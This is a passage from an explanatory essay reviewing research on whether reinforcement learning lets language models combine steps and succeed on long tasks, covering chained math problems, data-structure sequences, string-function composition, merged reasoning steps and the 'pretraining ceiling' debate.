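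| None (starting model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lengths rising from 1 to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems removed nearly a quarter of the errors on them. Under pⁿ, that should lengthen the 50% horizon by about a third. But most of the loss along a chain came from σ, which this training barely changed. The two-problem factor was 0.49 afterwards, about the same as before. With the factors unchanged, the same improvement lengthens the horizon by only about 6%.

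Training on chains of rising length raised accuracy on single problems by about as much, but it also raised the two-problem factor to 0.79. Success on five-problem chains grew by a factor of 2.75, and higher accuracy on single problems accounts for a factor of only about 1.2.

The two weaker rows show less than they seem to. Training on chains of five gave the model few rewards to learn from, since it solved fewer than 4% of them at the start, but it still improved performance on pairs. Training on mixed lengths made the model much worse, although the theory in *h1* implies only that it should be slower. The decline probably reflects an unstable run, and with just 200 training samples per length, I wouldn't take it as evidence that mixed lengths can't work.

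The model trained on rising lengths also stayed well ahead on chains of six, seven and eight problems, which were longer than any it had trained on, even when every model had 128 attempts per chain. The results of the model trained with RL on ordinary single problems soon converged with the starting model's. Motwani and colleagues conclude that training on chains taught the model new capabilities.

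However, as with the two bug-fixing agents, RL could have produced a gap of this size just by making the model more reliable on each problem. On chains of up to five problems, the starting model solved each problem after the first about 46% of the time, and the trained model did so 58% of the time. If those rates held for longer chains, the two models would solve a chain of eight in 0.3% and 1.9% of attempts (the trained model's measured rate was 2.2%). With 128 attempts, their chances of solving it at least once would be 35% and 92%.

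The gains from RL on chained problems extended beyond the chain format. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on single problems. On a set of logic puzzles, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while RL on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on long documents rose only a few points, and geometry scores fell slightly.

### Are chained problems simply harder?

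One objection is that the later problems in these chains differ from those in the original set, because an earlier answer replaces one of their numbers. A letter in a word problem may now run to hundreds of pages, and a division that used to come out even may leave a fraction. If the model solves only 42% of the altered problems when given them one at a time, then multiplying the separate accuracies predicts its accuracy on the chain, and σ measures only the effect of awkward numbers.

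*h1* contains a partial test that uses another set of chains, built in a different way. The researchers took problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewrote a number in each as a function of the previous answer, keeping its value the same so that the original solution still applied. If the previous answer is 12 and the next problem uses the number 15, the new text replaces 15 with the previous answer plus 3. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before RL, in percent, beside the predictions of pⁿ.

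| Problems in the chain | Predicted by pⁿ | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 29.4 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 26.0 |

The factor for two problems is 0.96 here rather than 0.51. Except on the three-problem chains, accuracy on a whole chain is close to the product of the accuracies on its separate problems, so the objection is serious.

It isn't decisive, because the model is more than twice as large and the problems are different. The problems are also unaltered, so if the original problem was in the pretraining data, a model may solve it despite getting the previous answer wrong, by recalling the missing number or the solution itself.

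Other results in *h1* are hard to explain by awkward numbers alone. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 78% of single GSM8K problems, nearly as many as the Qwen model, but only 11.8% of two-problem chains, a factor of 0.19. Altered numbers should have hurt two models of similar size and accuracy by similar amounts. After training on chains of up to two problems, the Llama model solved 35.1% of two-problem chains, though its accuracy on single problems rose by only about two points.

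The kind of mistake matters too. In a five-problem chain that the researchers print in full, the arithmetic was easy, but the untrained Qwen model lost track of what the numbers stood for. It correctly worked out that Peter paid $20, and the next problem should have started with 20 gallons of root beer. Instead, the model divided 20 by 4, started again with 5 gallons, and then subtracted the number of party guests from the number of gallons. Its final answer was −20, but the correct answer was 25.

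That is one example, and the researchers chose it. A cleaner test would give the model each altered problem on its own, with the number already filled in, and use that accuracy as p. I suspect σ would then be between 0.51 and 1 for the Qwen model, because altered inputs explain part of the shortfall and lost results explain the rest.

### Single operations and sequences

Computer-science exercises make this comparison easier to control, because a program can generate the same operation alone or in a sequence and check the result exactly. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues used five data structures, which are standard ways of storing information in a program. The simplest is an array, an ordered list with positions counted from 0. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the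 array [1, 2, 3], which makes [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which makes [2, 5, 4, 3].

One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Both received the same number of RL updates and were rewarded only for a correct final result. Training tasks had lengths of 5 to 10, and test tasks went up to 30. Each kind of composed task in the table adds a difficulty to the one above it.

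| Composed task | After RL on single operations | After RL on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The same operation repeated (insertions) | Marginal gain | Better at single operations and at sequences |
| Different operations mixed (insertions and deletions) | Little or no gain | Clearly better at sequences, and about as good at single operations as the copy that trained on them |
| Branches worked out separately, then merged (building a segment tree) | Accuracy soon near zero | Much better, but falling sharply with length |

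Training therefore transferred poorly from the parts of a task to the whole, but well in the other direction. The result on mixed sequences was the same for two other instruction-tuned models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The segment-tree result is the least informative about premise 3, although it looks the most damaging. Every version of the model was near its ceiling on the single operations, yet the copy trained on them almost always failed the whole task. A segment tree stores a summary of every part of a list, and building one takes many small operations. For a list of n numbers, the splits, leaves, merges and finished nodes add up to 5n − 3 operations, or 147 for a list of 30. A model that gets 97% of operations right would complete all 147 about 1% of the time, so pⁿ predicts near-zero success on a task of that length even when the single steps are nearly perfect.

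Training on the single operations also had little left to teach, since under GRPO a problem that every attempt solves contributes nothing.

The mixed sequences are better evidence, but they have a similar weakness. The two trained copies were about equally good at single operations but far apart on sequences, which suggests that isolated accuracy misses something. But per-step accuracies of 99% and 99.9% look about equal on a chart, and over 30 steps they give success rates of 74% and 97%. The copy trained on sequences also practiced several operations per example instead of one. The chains in *h1* are stronger evidence on this point, because the gap between the predicted and observed rates is too large for a small error in p to explain.

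He, Li and colleagues also tested whether composition makes up for a missing skill. They trained a model to build binary search trees, which sort single numbers, and then asked it to build a version that sorts points in two dimensions and needs a new kind of splitting step. The earlier training improved performance on the new task only slightly, while training directly on that task helped a great deal.

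### Why good steps can make bad sequences

Their explanation starts from the situations in which a model meets each step. Practice on single operations presents some mixture of situations, and a long run presents another. Let ε be the model's average error in the practice mixture. For a task of T steps, they prove that

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\text{expected visits to situation } c \text{ in a correct run}}{\text{share of } c \text{ in practice}}.$$

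If practice matches the run perfectly, C_T equals T, and the bound is close to what pⁿ gives when errors are rare. Any mismatch makes it larger.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model errs only on steps that come just after a switch from one operation to another, and errs on half of those. If such steps make up 2% of the isolated test, its measured error per step is 1%, and pⁿ predicts that it finishes 74% of 30-step tasks. If they make up 20% of the steps in real runs, its error per step there is 10%, and it finishes about 4%. The two bug-fixing agents described at the start had these same success rates, but here the isolated test predicts that a single model will match the better agent, and in real runs it performs like the worse one.

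In the worst case, a model can be accurate on isolated steps and still fail the whole task every time. He, Li and colleagues describe a model that inserts the numbers 1 to T into an empty list and makes a mistake only on the final insertion. It errs on just one in T insertions when they are tested in isolation, but every full run includes that insertion and therefore fails. With T at 100, pⁿ would predict a success rate of 37%.

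Ross and Bagnell's learner had not learned how to act in the states it reached through its own mistakes. Here the unfamiliar situations arise even when every step is correct, so better recovery from mistakes would not remove the problem. Tasks with branches also require choosing which of several possible operations to do next, and practice on single operations never involves that choice.

The reverse transfer is easier to explain. The first operation in a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake there always ruins the result, a model can't fail that operation more often than it fails whole sequences.

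The proof assumes that a model's chance of error depends only on the available operations and their inputs, not on the rest of the prompt. Self-conditioning and the decline in accuracy over long transcripts both violate this assumption, so real agents may do worse than the bound allows. The experiments scored only final results, because asking for intermediate ones lowered accuracy. They therefore can't show whether failed runs went wrong at the switches, as the explanation predicts.

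He, Li and colleagues also ran a small pilot of the comparison on tool use. They trained one copy of the model on 300 requests that needed a single function call, and another on 300 that needed several, such as fetching the weather for a number of cities. The same asymmetry appeared on 300 test requests. But a call for Paris doesn't depend on the result of a call for Rome, so these requests hardly involve composition. A model rewarded 300 times for making exactly one call may have learned to make only one call. The pilot shows that training on single calls can teach a bad habit, but it provides little evidence about long tasks.

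### Short training that serves long runs

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can get better at long mathematics tasks without training on them, although the evidence above might suggest that such training is necessary. Setlur and Kumar, who drew the distinction between sharpening and discovery, also worked on the paper.

The method divides long reasoning into rounds. In each round, the model works on the problem for up to about 16,000 tokens and then writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The system deletes the reasoning, and the model starts the next round with only the problem and the summary. Over 32 rounds, the model can reason for about half a million tokens without ever having to continue a text longer than it is used to.

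For training, Wu and colleagues let the model run three rounds, sampled new attempts starting from some of the summaries, and rewarded each attempt by its own final answer. They also stored summaries and restarted from them later, so the model practiced late rounds without first generating the earlier ones. No attempt exceeded the 16,000-token limit.

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The tests were the November 2025 round of HMMT (a mathematics competition), IMO-AnswerBench (rewritten olympiad problems) and FrontierScience (problems in physics, chemistry and biology). With summaries, the model had 12 rounds on HMMT and 16 on the other two tests. The figures are the percentages of problems solved.

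| Training and method | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, one round | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| No further training, with summaries | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Standard RL, with summaries | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| RL on rounds that start from summaries | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

The last model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with the half-million-token budget, which is far longer than anything in its training. Nearly two thirds of the HMMT gain in the table came from the summaries alone, before any training, so the starting model could already use its own notes.

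The gap Wu and colleagues stress between standard RL and their method is large on HMMT but no more than a point on FrontierScience. Standard RL, which rewarded complete solutions written in one go, improved the results of long, summarized runs on all three tests. Training on separate problems therefore transferred at least somewhat to longer work, which tempers the pessimistic conclusion from the data-structure experiments.

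But the stored summaries made a large difference. On AIME 2025 with 12 rounds, a second stage of training added 9.4 points to the first stage's score when it used the summaries and about 4 when it didn't. With only one round, where late summaries don't matter, the second stage with summaries added 2.7. Short training worked best when the short pieces came from late in long runs, as the account of unfamiliar situations would predict.

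Wu and colleagues also tried longer runs on problems that the starting model had failed in 256 independent attempts. Given 16 attempts of 16 rounds each, or 256 rounds in all, the starting model solved about 20% of them, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Some of these successes may be luck, since another 256 independent attempts might also have solved a few. Even so, failure at pass@256 didn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem.

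But *Reasoning Cache* is mostly evidence about recovery from mistakes, not about tasks with hundreds of steps that must all go right, even though the model reasons for half a million tokens. On a mathematics problem, the model can start over in any round, and when given a summary, it most often checked it. An early mistake wastes a round but needn't ruin the answer.

Each round also ends with an answer that a program can grade, whereas the bug-fixing agent may work for a hundred steps before any test passes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards discourage early rounds that only explore. The rounds also had to be long enough to produce useful summaries. Halving their length did no harm, but cutting it to a quarter lowered accuracy substantially, because the summaries then recorded so little progress that the model tended to start again from scratch.

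### The version of premise 3 that survives

Premise 3 doesn't need errors to be independent, and it doesn't need a step to be as easy inside a task as outside it. Let qⱼ be the probability that the model gets step j right during the run, given that every earlier step was right. If no mistake gets repaired, the chance of finishing is

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n,$$

which follows from the definition of conditional probability. When these errors are small, the 50% horizon is still about 0.69 divided by their average. (If the agent repairs some mistakes, only the fatal ones count.) Small reductions in the error inside long runs therefore do produce large gains in horizon, as the premise claims.

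The argument fails when it uses accuracy on isolated steps as q. Suppose the bug-fixing agent goes wrong at 0.5% of steps because the step itself is hard for it, and at another 0.5% because it has lost track of something earlier in the run. Its total error is 1%, and its horizon is 69 steps. Halving only the first kind of error, the kind that appears in isolated tests, lowers the total to 0.75% and raises the horizon to 92 steps. Someone who knew only the isolated scores would have expected the horizon to double, from 138 steps to 277.

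The restart test described earlier can measure q, as long as the starting states come from well into long runs and the model sees the whole transcript that led to them. Giving the model a tidy summary of the state instead would make the step easier than it really is and leave out the errors that chains of easy problems reveal.

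## Does reinforcement learning create the ability to combine steps?

RL on the chained math problems in *h1* made a model better at using the result of one step in the next, but the experiment doesn't show whether RL taught the model to combine steps or brought out an ability it already had. The argument holds only if the model already had the ability, because a long task depends on combining steps as much as on doing them.

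It is hard to tell whether an ordinary model gained the ability to combine steps from RL, because its pretraining text may have contained the same combinations. Several groups have therefore invented steps that no model could have seen, taught a model each step separately, and introduced combinations only once RL began.

### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that change text, for example by reversing it, removing its vowels or deleting repeated letters. They gave the functions names like func_16 that don't reveal what they do. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

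To teach the single functions, the researchers showed the model a definition and asked for the function's output on a short text. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to remember what each function, such as func_16, does. The RL prompts gave only the function names, and the reward was 1 if the final text was correct and 0 otherwise. One copy of the model practiced single functions, another practiced pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third practiced both. The researchers then tested all three on functions they had left out of RL.

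A model trained with RL on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If errors were independent and combining functions added no difficulty, it would solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of three-function problems. It solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no three-function problems. When RL included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although no training problem had more than two functions.

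RL on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort the responses to three-function problems. Without RL on pairs, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the combination, and more than a third came from misreading how the functions fitted together. In one two-function problem, the model had to apply one function to one text and another function to a second text, then put the results side by side. The starting model stopped after the first function. The copy that had practiced single functions also applied the second, but to the output of the first. After RL on pairs, none of the failures came from ignoring the combination, and errors in single functions became the most common kind of failure (55%).

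Some of those remaining errors may still come from combining functions. The model had learned each function on texts of three to ten characters, but the later functions in a chain often had to work on longer ones. For example, if one function doubles every letter of a ten-character text and the next appends a reversed copy of the result, the text grows to forty characters.

Yuan and colleagues also cite pass@k results. On pairs of functions, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model when given many attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. But on five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, but a model that had only become more reliable at each step would also pull ahead on long problems. The change in the kinds of mistake is better evidence,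 because it shows that RL on pairs mainly reduced errors in combining functions.

*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar weakness in mathematics. RL on separate skills raised accuracy on one of them, a type of polygon problem, by nearly 70 points from 13%. But it gave only a limited ability to combine the skills. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the training never rewarded combining them.

### From strings to arithmetic

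If RL on pairs taught the model only to handle these particular functions, it shouldn't help with anything else. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach a target of 99 with 95 + 18 − 14.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on single string functions and basic Countdown problems, then ran RL on strings only. The model solved about 17% of three-number Countdown problems before RL, about 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. On four-number problems, the model whose RL included pairs reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that had practiced pairs of string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely.

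Something general therefore transferred from strings to Countdown, but it helped only a model that already had the basic steps. It may not have been an understanding of how to combine steps, because a model that had learned to stop after one operation would also improve at Countdown if RL on strings taught it to continue.

### Recalling and reading

Cheng, Yin and colleagues asked when RL can combine two different abilities. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), they invented thousands of biographies, taught some of the facts to a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, by fine-tuning, and supplied other facts only in the prompt. Recall questions require only memorized facts, reading questions require only the prompt, and mixed questions require both. For example, a mixed question might ask what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The model might read in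 the prompt who the editor is, then remember who her partner is and what he does.

The table gives the percentage of mixed questions that the model answered correctly. Each question used a chain of facts that was familiar from training, arranged familiar relations (such as "spouse" or "mentor") in a new way, or included at least one relation that no training question had used.

| Training | Familiar chains | New arrangements | New relation |
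|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on recall and reading questions | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| The same kinds of question, with RL on some of them | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on recall and reading, then RL on mixed questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning on mixed questions only | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| Fine-tuning on all three kinds together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

More RL on the separate abilities did little for mixed questions, just as RL on single functions did little for pairs. RL on 12,800 mixed questions roughly doubled the scores. Fine-tuning on mixed questions alone gave the best scores on familiar relations and the worst on new ones, which suggests that the model had largely memorized which chains lead where. (Another of their tables gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for what appears to be the same model, which would only widen the gap.)

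Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on recall alone or on reading alone, and the same RL on mixed questions produced little generalization. They also prepared models that had seen a few mixed questions and started RL with about the same score as the model that had both abilities. Those models gained almost nothing. Having both abilities therefore predicted the gain from RL much better than the starting score on mixed questions did.

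As in the string experiment, RL shifted the errors from combining steps to performing the individual steps. Before RL, 86% of the persistent failures first went wrong at a fact the model should have read in the prompt, usually early in the chain. After RL, 70% first went wrong at a fact it should have remembered, usually near the end.

The last row of the table weakens the claim that only RL can produce this ability. Fine-tuning on all three kinds of question came within eight points of RL on the hardest chains and beat it on the others. Cheng and colleagues reply that such a mixture is less realistic because worked examples of the combined task are scarce. That is a good reason to use RL, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't produce the same ability.

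### What RL needs before it can start

RL can strengthen a way of joining steps only if the model sometimes joins them that way already. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a formula for how strongly a reward favors it. Suppose that a share f of the model's attempts pass the first result on correctly. Let r₁ be the success rate of those attempts, r₀ the success rate of the rest, and r the overall rate. Among successful attempts, the share that pass the result on correctly exceeds f by

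$$\frac{f(1-f)(r_1-r_0)}{r}.$$

Suppose a model correctly passes the result of one step to the next in 10% of attempts. If it succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 5% of the others, then 57% of its successes contain the correct join, and training on the rewards will make the join much more common. If the model never makes the join (f = 0), none of its successes contain it, so RL has no examples of it to reinforce.

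This may explain the tension that *Select and Improve* (2026) describes between its results and those of Yuan and colleagues. In its experiment on chained algebra problems, RL failed to teach a model to combine skills it already had separately unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. When it had, RL extended the ability to problems of three to five parts.

But Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-part problems, which their model already solved some of the time, while *Select and Improve* used problems of three to five parts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has at least one success in 81% of groups of 16 attempts. If it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, and the other groups contribute nothing to training under GRPO. RL might well have worked in *Select and Improve* too if it had started with two-part problems.

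Kong and colleagues used string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues, but fine-tuned their model on worked three-function problems instead of single functions. From that starting point, they ran RL on either single functions or three-function problems, with the same number of updates. On new four-function problems, the model scored 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single functions, and 42.6% after RL on three-function problems.

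Kong and colleagues also left 8 of the 24 functions out of RL, although the fine-tuning had covered all of them. The model then did worse on problems that used those eight. Adding practice on the missing functions on their own did not restore performance on longer problems, but adding practice on combinations that contained them largely did. So the skill at combining that RL teaches is only partly general. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions that were not in its RL training, but Kong and colleagues' results suggest that it would have done better if it had practiced combining those functions during RL.

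In another run, Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the fine-tuning but included every function in RL. Accuracy on new three-function combinations reached 36%, compared with 55% when the fine-tuning covered all the functions. RL struggles to fill such a gap because the functions have meaningless names and no definitions, so the model can learn what each one does only by guessing outputs until a guess earns a reward. The published scores aren't broken down by function, so it's unclear whether the model learned any of the four.

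### Steps that RL merges into one

In the experiments so far, RL made models better at combining steps they already knew. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a case in which RL also produced new steps. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had been trained on.

The language has rules for replacing short strings with single letters. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained long sequences of these replacements, forwards and backwards, always one rule at a time. In RL, the model received a long string and earned a reward if it reached the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took up to four steps too many to fit within that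 limit.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could solve problems of the hardest kind within 16 attempts. It did so by merging steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check whether each merged step was valid. RL first made the ordinary steps more reliable. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and were more common than ordinary ones after about 12,500 updates. By the end of training, most merged steps were ones the model had used at earlier stages.

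This goes beyond premise 2, which says that RL mainly reduces errors and improves recovery. Merging steps lengthens the horizon by reducing the number of steps that can go wrong. At a 1% error per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. If each merged step replaces three old ones and fails no more often than one of them did, the 50% horizon rises to at least 207 of the old steps.

The token limit made merging steps necessary here, and an agent with plenty of tokens has less reason to do it. The bug-fixing agent could still benefit from merging, for example by writing one script that edits twelve files instead of editing them one by one. But pretraining data contains many such scripts, so this merged step would probably not be new.

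Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary symbols and first taught the model to simplify one operation at a time. On 160 circuits too long to simplify this way within the limit, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of them within 16 attempts, and every solution used a valid merged step.

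The next table shows how far the merged steps carried over to circuits the model had not trained on. "X xor Y" is true when exactly one of X and Y is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

| Merged step | Needed during RL | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
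| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied the merged steps to new variables and to one rule that RL had never required. That rule resembles the two trained ones because in all three, part of the expression has a constant value and drops out. The last rule works differently, and the model never used it. The model therefore learned a family of shortcuts from RL, but not a general ability to look for them.

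### Why imitating successes was not enough

Yuan et al. and Abdulsalam et al. both compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts problems, the researchers discard the failures, and the model learns to imitate the successes. Several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on pairs of string functions gave 15% accuracy on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on combinations of three. RL on the same problems gave 64% on new pairs and 27% on combinations of three. In the artificial language, rejection fine-tuning improved faster than RL at first but then levelled off.

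Both methods learn only from the model's own attempts, so the difference is surprising if RL simply makes successful attempts more common. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace it to the failures. Suppose that GRPO samples G attempts at a problem and n succeed. If a particular habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the update strengthens or weakens the habit according to the sign of

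$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes, where it happened to do no harm, and in three of the failures. The shortcut's share of successes minus its share of failures is 2/4 − 3/4, which is negative, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model to copy the shortcut from half of its examples. The same thing happened in the artificial language, where rejection fine-tuning also led the model to try many merged steps, most of them invalid.

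RL's advantage is practical and doesn't come from a special ability to create skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction. With the limited samples of a real training run, comparing successes with failures matters a great deal. Imitating worked solutions written by a program has a similar weakness. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, it worked well at the lengths used in training but much worse on larger problems, where RL held up better.

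### Could the models already combine steps?

People who think that RL only elicits existing abilities can reasonably reply to most of these experiments that pretraining data is full of worked combinations, including proofs, recipes, and programs in which one function calls another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost certainly trained on many nested function calls before Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 116,000 examples that each involved a single function. That fine-tuning may have taught it to handle one function and stop, which it did in more than half of its failures. If so, RL on pairs of functions would have corrected a problem that the fine-tuning had created.

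This explanation also fits the transfer to Countdown. A simple control would be to give the original model the function definitions in the prompt and ask for the output of two or three nested functions. If the model did well, that would mean it could already combine functions and the fine-tuning had suppressed the ability.

The numbers are also compatible with RL strengthening a weak ability to combine functions. The model that practiced single functions got 90% of them right but solved fewer than 25% of pairs, so it joined two functions correctly at most about 31% of the time (0.25/0.9²). A three-function problem requires two such joins and three correct functions, which gives a success rate of at most 7%. Accuracy on these problems started at about 5%. Repeated unreliable joins could therefore explain the near-total failure on longer problems without a separate inability to handle three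 functions.

The reply is even stronger for the biographies. Cheng and colleagues call recall and reading "atomic" skills, but their recall and reading questions already required chains of two to five facts. So the model had practiced combining facts extensively but lacked practice switching between memory and the prompt. It answered 24% to 35% of mixed questions correctly before seeing any. Training on 50 mixed examples improved it significantly, with either RL or ordinary fine-tuning. Fifty examples are hardly enough to teach a model to reason in chains, so it presumably only needed to learn to use that ability on mixed questions.

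Researchers who control the pretraining can check how much of the ability comes from it. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their artificial pretraining data showed several reductions in a row. When such sequences were rare, RL never reliably discovered merged steps. In another version, the data contained as many reductions as in a successful training run, but scattered instead of in sequence. RL again did badly, so seeing each step often was not enough; the model needed to have seen steps in sequence.

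*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which also controlled all of the pretraining data, found that RL raised pass@128 on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not on tasks that pretraining already covered or that were far beyond it.

Both results support the view that RL builds on combinations the model has seen before, but they don't show that pretraining had already supplied the finished ability. The artificial language contained sequences of reductions but no merged steps, and a thousand attempts at each of the hardest problems produced no solution. It is hard to describe what RL did there as bringing out something the model could already do.

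Each RL update can only reinforce what the current model already does, because it needs that model to make a successful attempt. But the model changes during training, so what RL produces need not have been there from the start. After 10,000 updates, the model may often do something that the original model would practically never have done, and build its next discovery on that. New merged steps kept appearing throughout the RL run, most often around 10,000 updates.

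### Is a new combination a new skill?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues define new skills as strategies that let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before by systematically combining what it can already do. They take the idea from research on how people learn, particularly the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 argument that people acquire skills by combining simpler ones. By this definition, RL taught new skills in the string, biography and circuit experiments. But the definition is fairly easy to meet, because any combination that turns failure into regular success counts.

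The argument about long tasks uses a stricter standard, under which a skill is new only if it is a new kind of step. By that standard, the results are mixed. The string and biography experiments mostly show RL improving the model's ability to combine steps, which it could already do some of the time. It succeeded too often before RL for the skill to have been missing, but failed too often for the failures to count as slips. The merged steps in the artificial language are new by either standard, since the model almost never produced them before RL and relied on them afterwards.

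*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues' work as evidence that the gains from RL cannot all come from reweighting, which means making some of a model's existing outputs more likely. The starting model produced almost no complete solutions to the longer problems, so this conclusion is right if reweighting applies only to complete solutions. But it is less clear if reweighting can apply to parts of a solution, because making each connection between steps more likely would produce complete solutions that had been too rare to sample.

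Wherever researchers compared the two, RL on combinations of steps helped far more than RL on separate steps. Training on short combinations also helped with longer ones, provided that the model could already do the individual steps and sometimes combine them correctly before RL. So the claim that "the base model can do every step" has to include combining the steps, and each way of combining them needs to be tested like any other step.

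Even then, most of these tasks specify what the model should combine. The expression func_2(func_16(x)) shows which function to apply first, and a question about the editor's business partner gives the facts to look up in order. An agent fixing a bug has to choose the steps itself. *Primitives and Paths* describes experiments in which RL mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already find, while weak planning still kept them from solving less familiar problems. Countdown does require the model to choose the operations, and the trained model still failed on about 65% of three-number problems and 94% of four-number ones.

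A stronger test would use a base model with published training data, such as one of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers could search the data for a particular combination of real skills, measure how often the base model combines them, and then train it with RL on other combinations. If the model learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its data, and that it had almost never combined before RL, then RL would have created the ability to combine them.

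## Does the argument leave the pretraining ceiling with any content?

The pretraining-ceiling claim can mean at least three things, depending on what counts as going beyond a model's pretraining:

- Version A: RL never finds an output to which the base model gave zero probability.
- Version B: RL never solves a problem that the base model cannot solve within a stated number of attempts.
- Version C: RL never adds a new kind of step.

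### Zero probability

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero for a finite score. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that every finite text therefore has some probability of appearing. This means there are no zero-probability outputs for RL to find.

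The same is true of a network with random weights, so version A doesn't depend on pretraining. It also sets the same ceiling for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as for any later model, although Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that RL could get advanced reasoning out of GPT-2.

Some sampling settings do set a token's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues had their models sample only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so no other token could be chosen. But anyone can change that setting, so this isn't a limit of the model itself.

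Version A can still enter the debate through a definition. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. By that definition, RL could never have expanded the boundary in their search tasks, because the starting model would eventually produce any short answer by chance. But their evidence comes from 64 attempts per question, so it bears on version B. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of attempts, and they avoid the problem by basing their argument on realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024.

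### A stated number of attempts

Wu and colleagues make version B precise by counting a question as accessible to a model if a single attempt succeeds with a probability s above some threshold. In n attempts, the model succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so n determines how rare a success they can reliably detect. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to care about such probabilities. It argues that post-training can succeed if, and only if, the pretrained model puts enough probability on good responses.

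Taken literally, version B is false if RL lets a model solve even one question that its starting model could not. Wu and colleagues compared an RL-trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, with its starting model on 3,404 questions in mathematics, code, logic and other subjects, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions, the RL-trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

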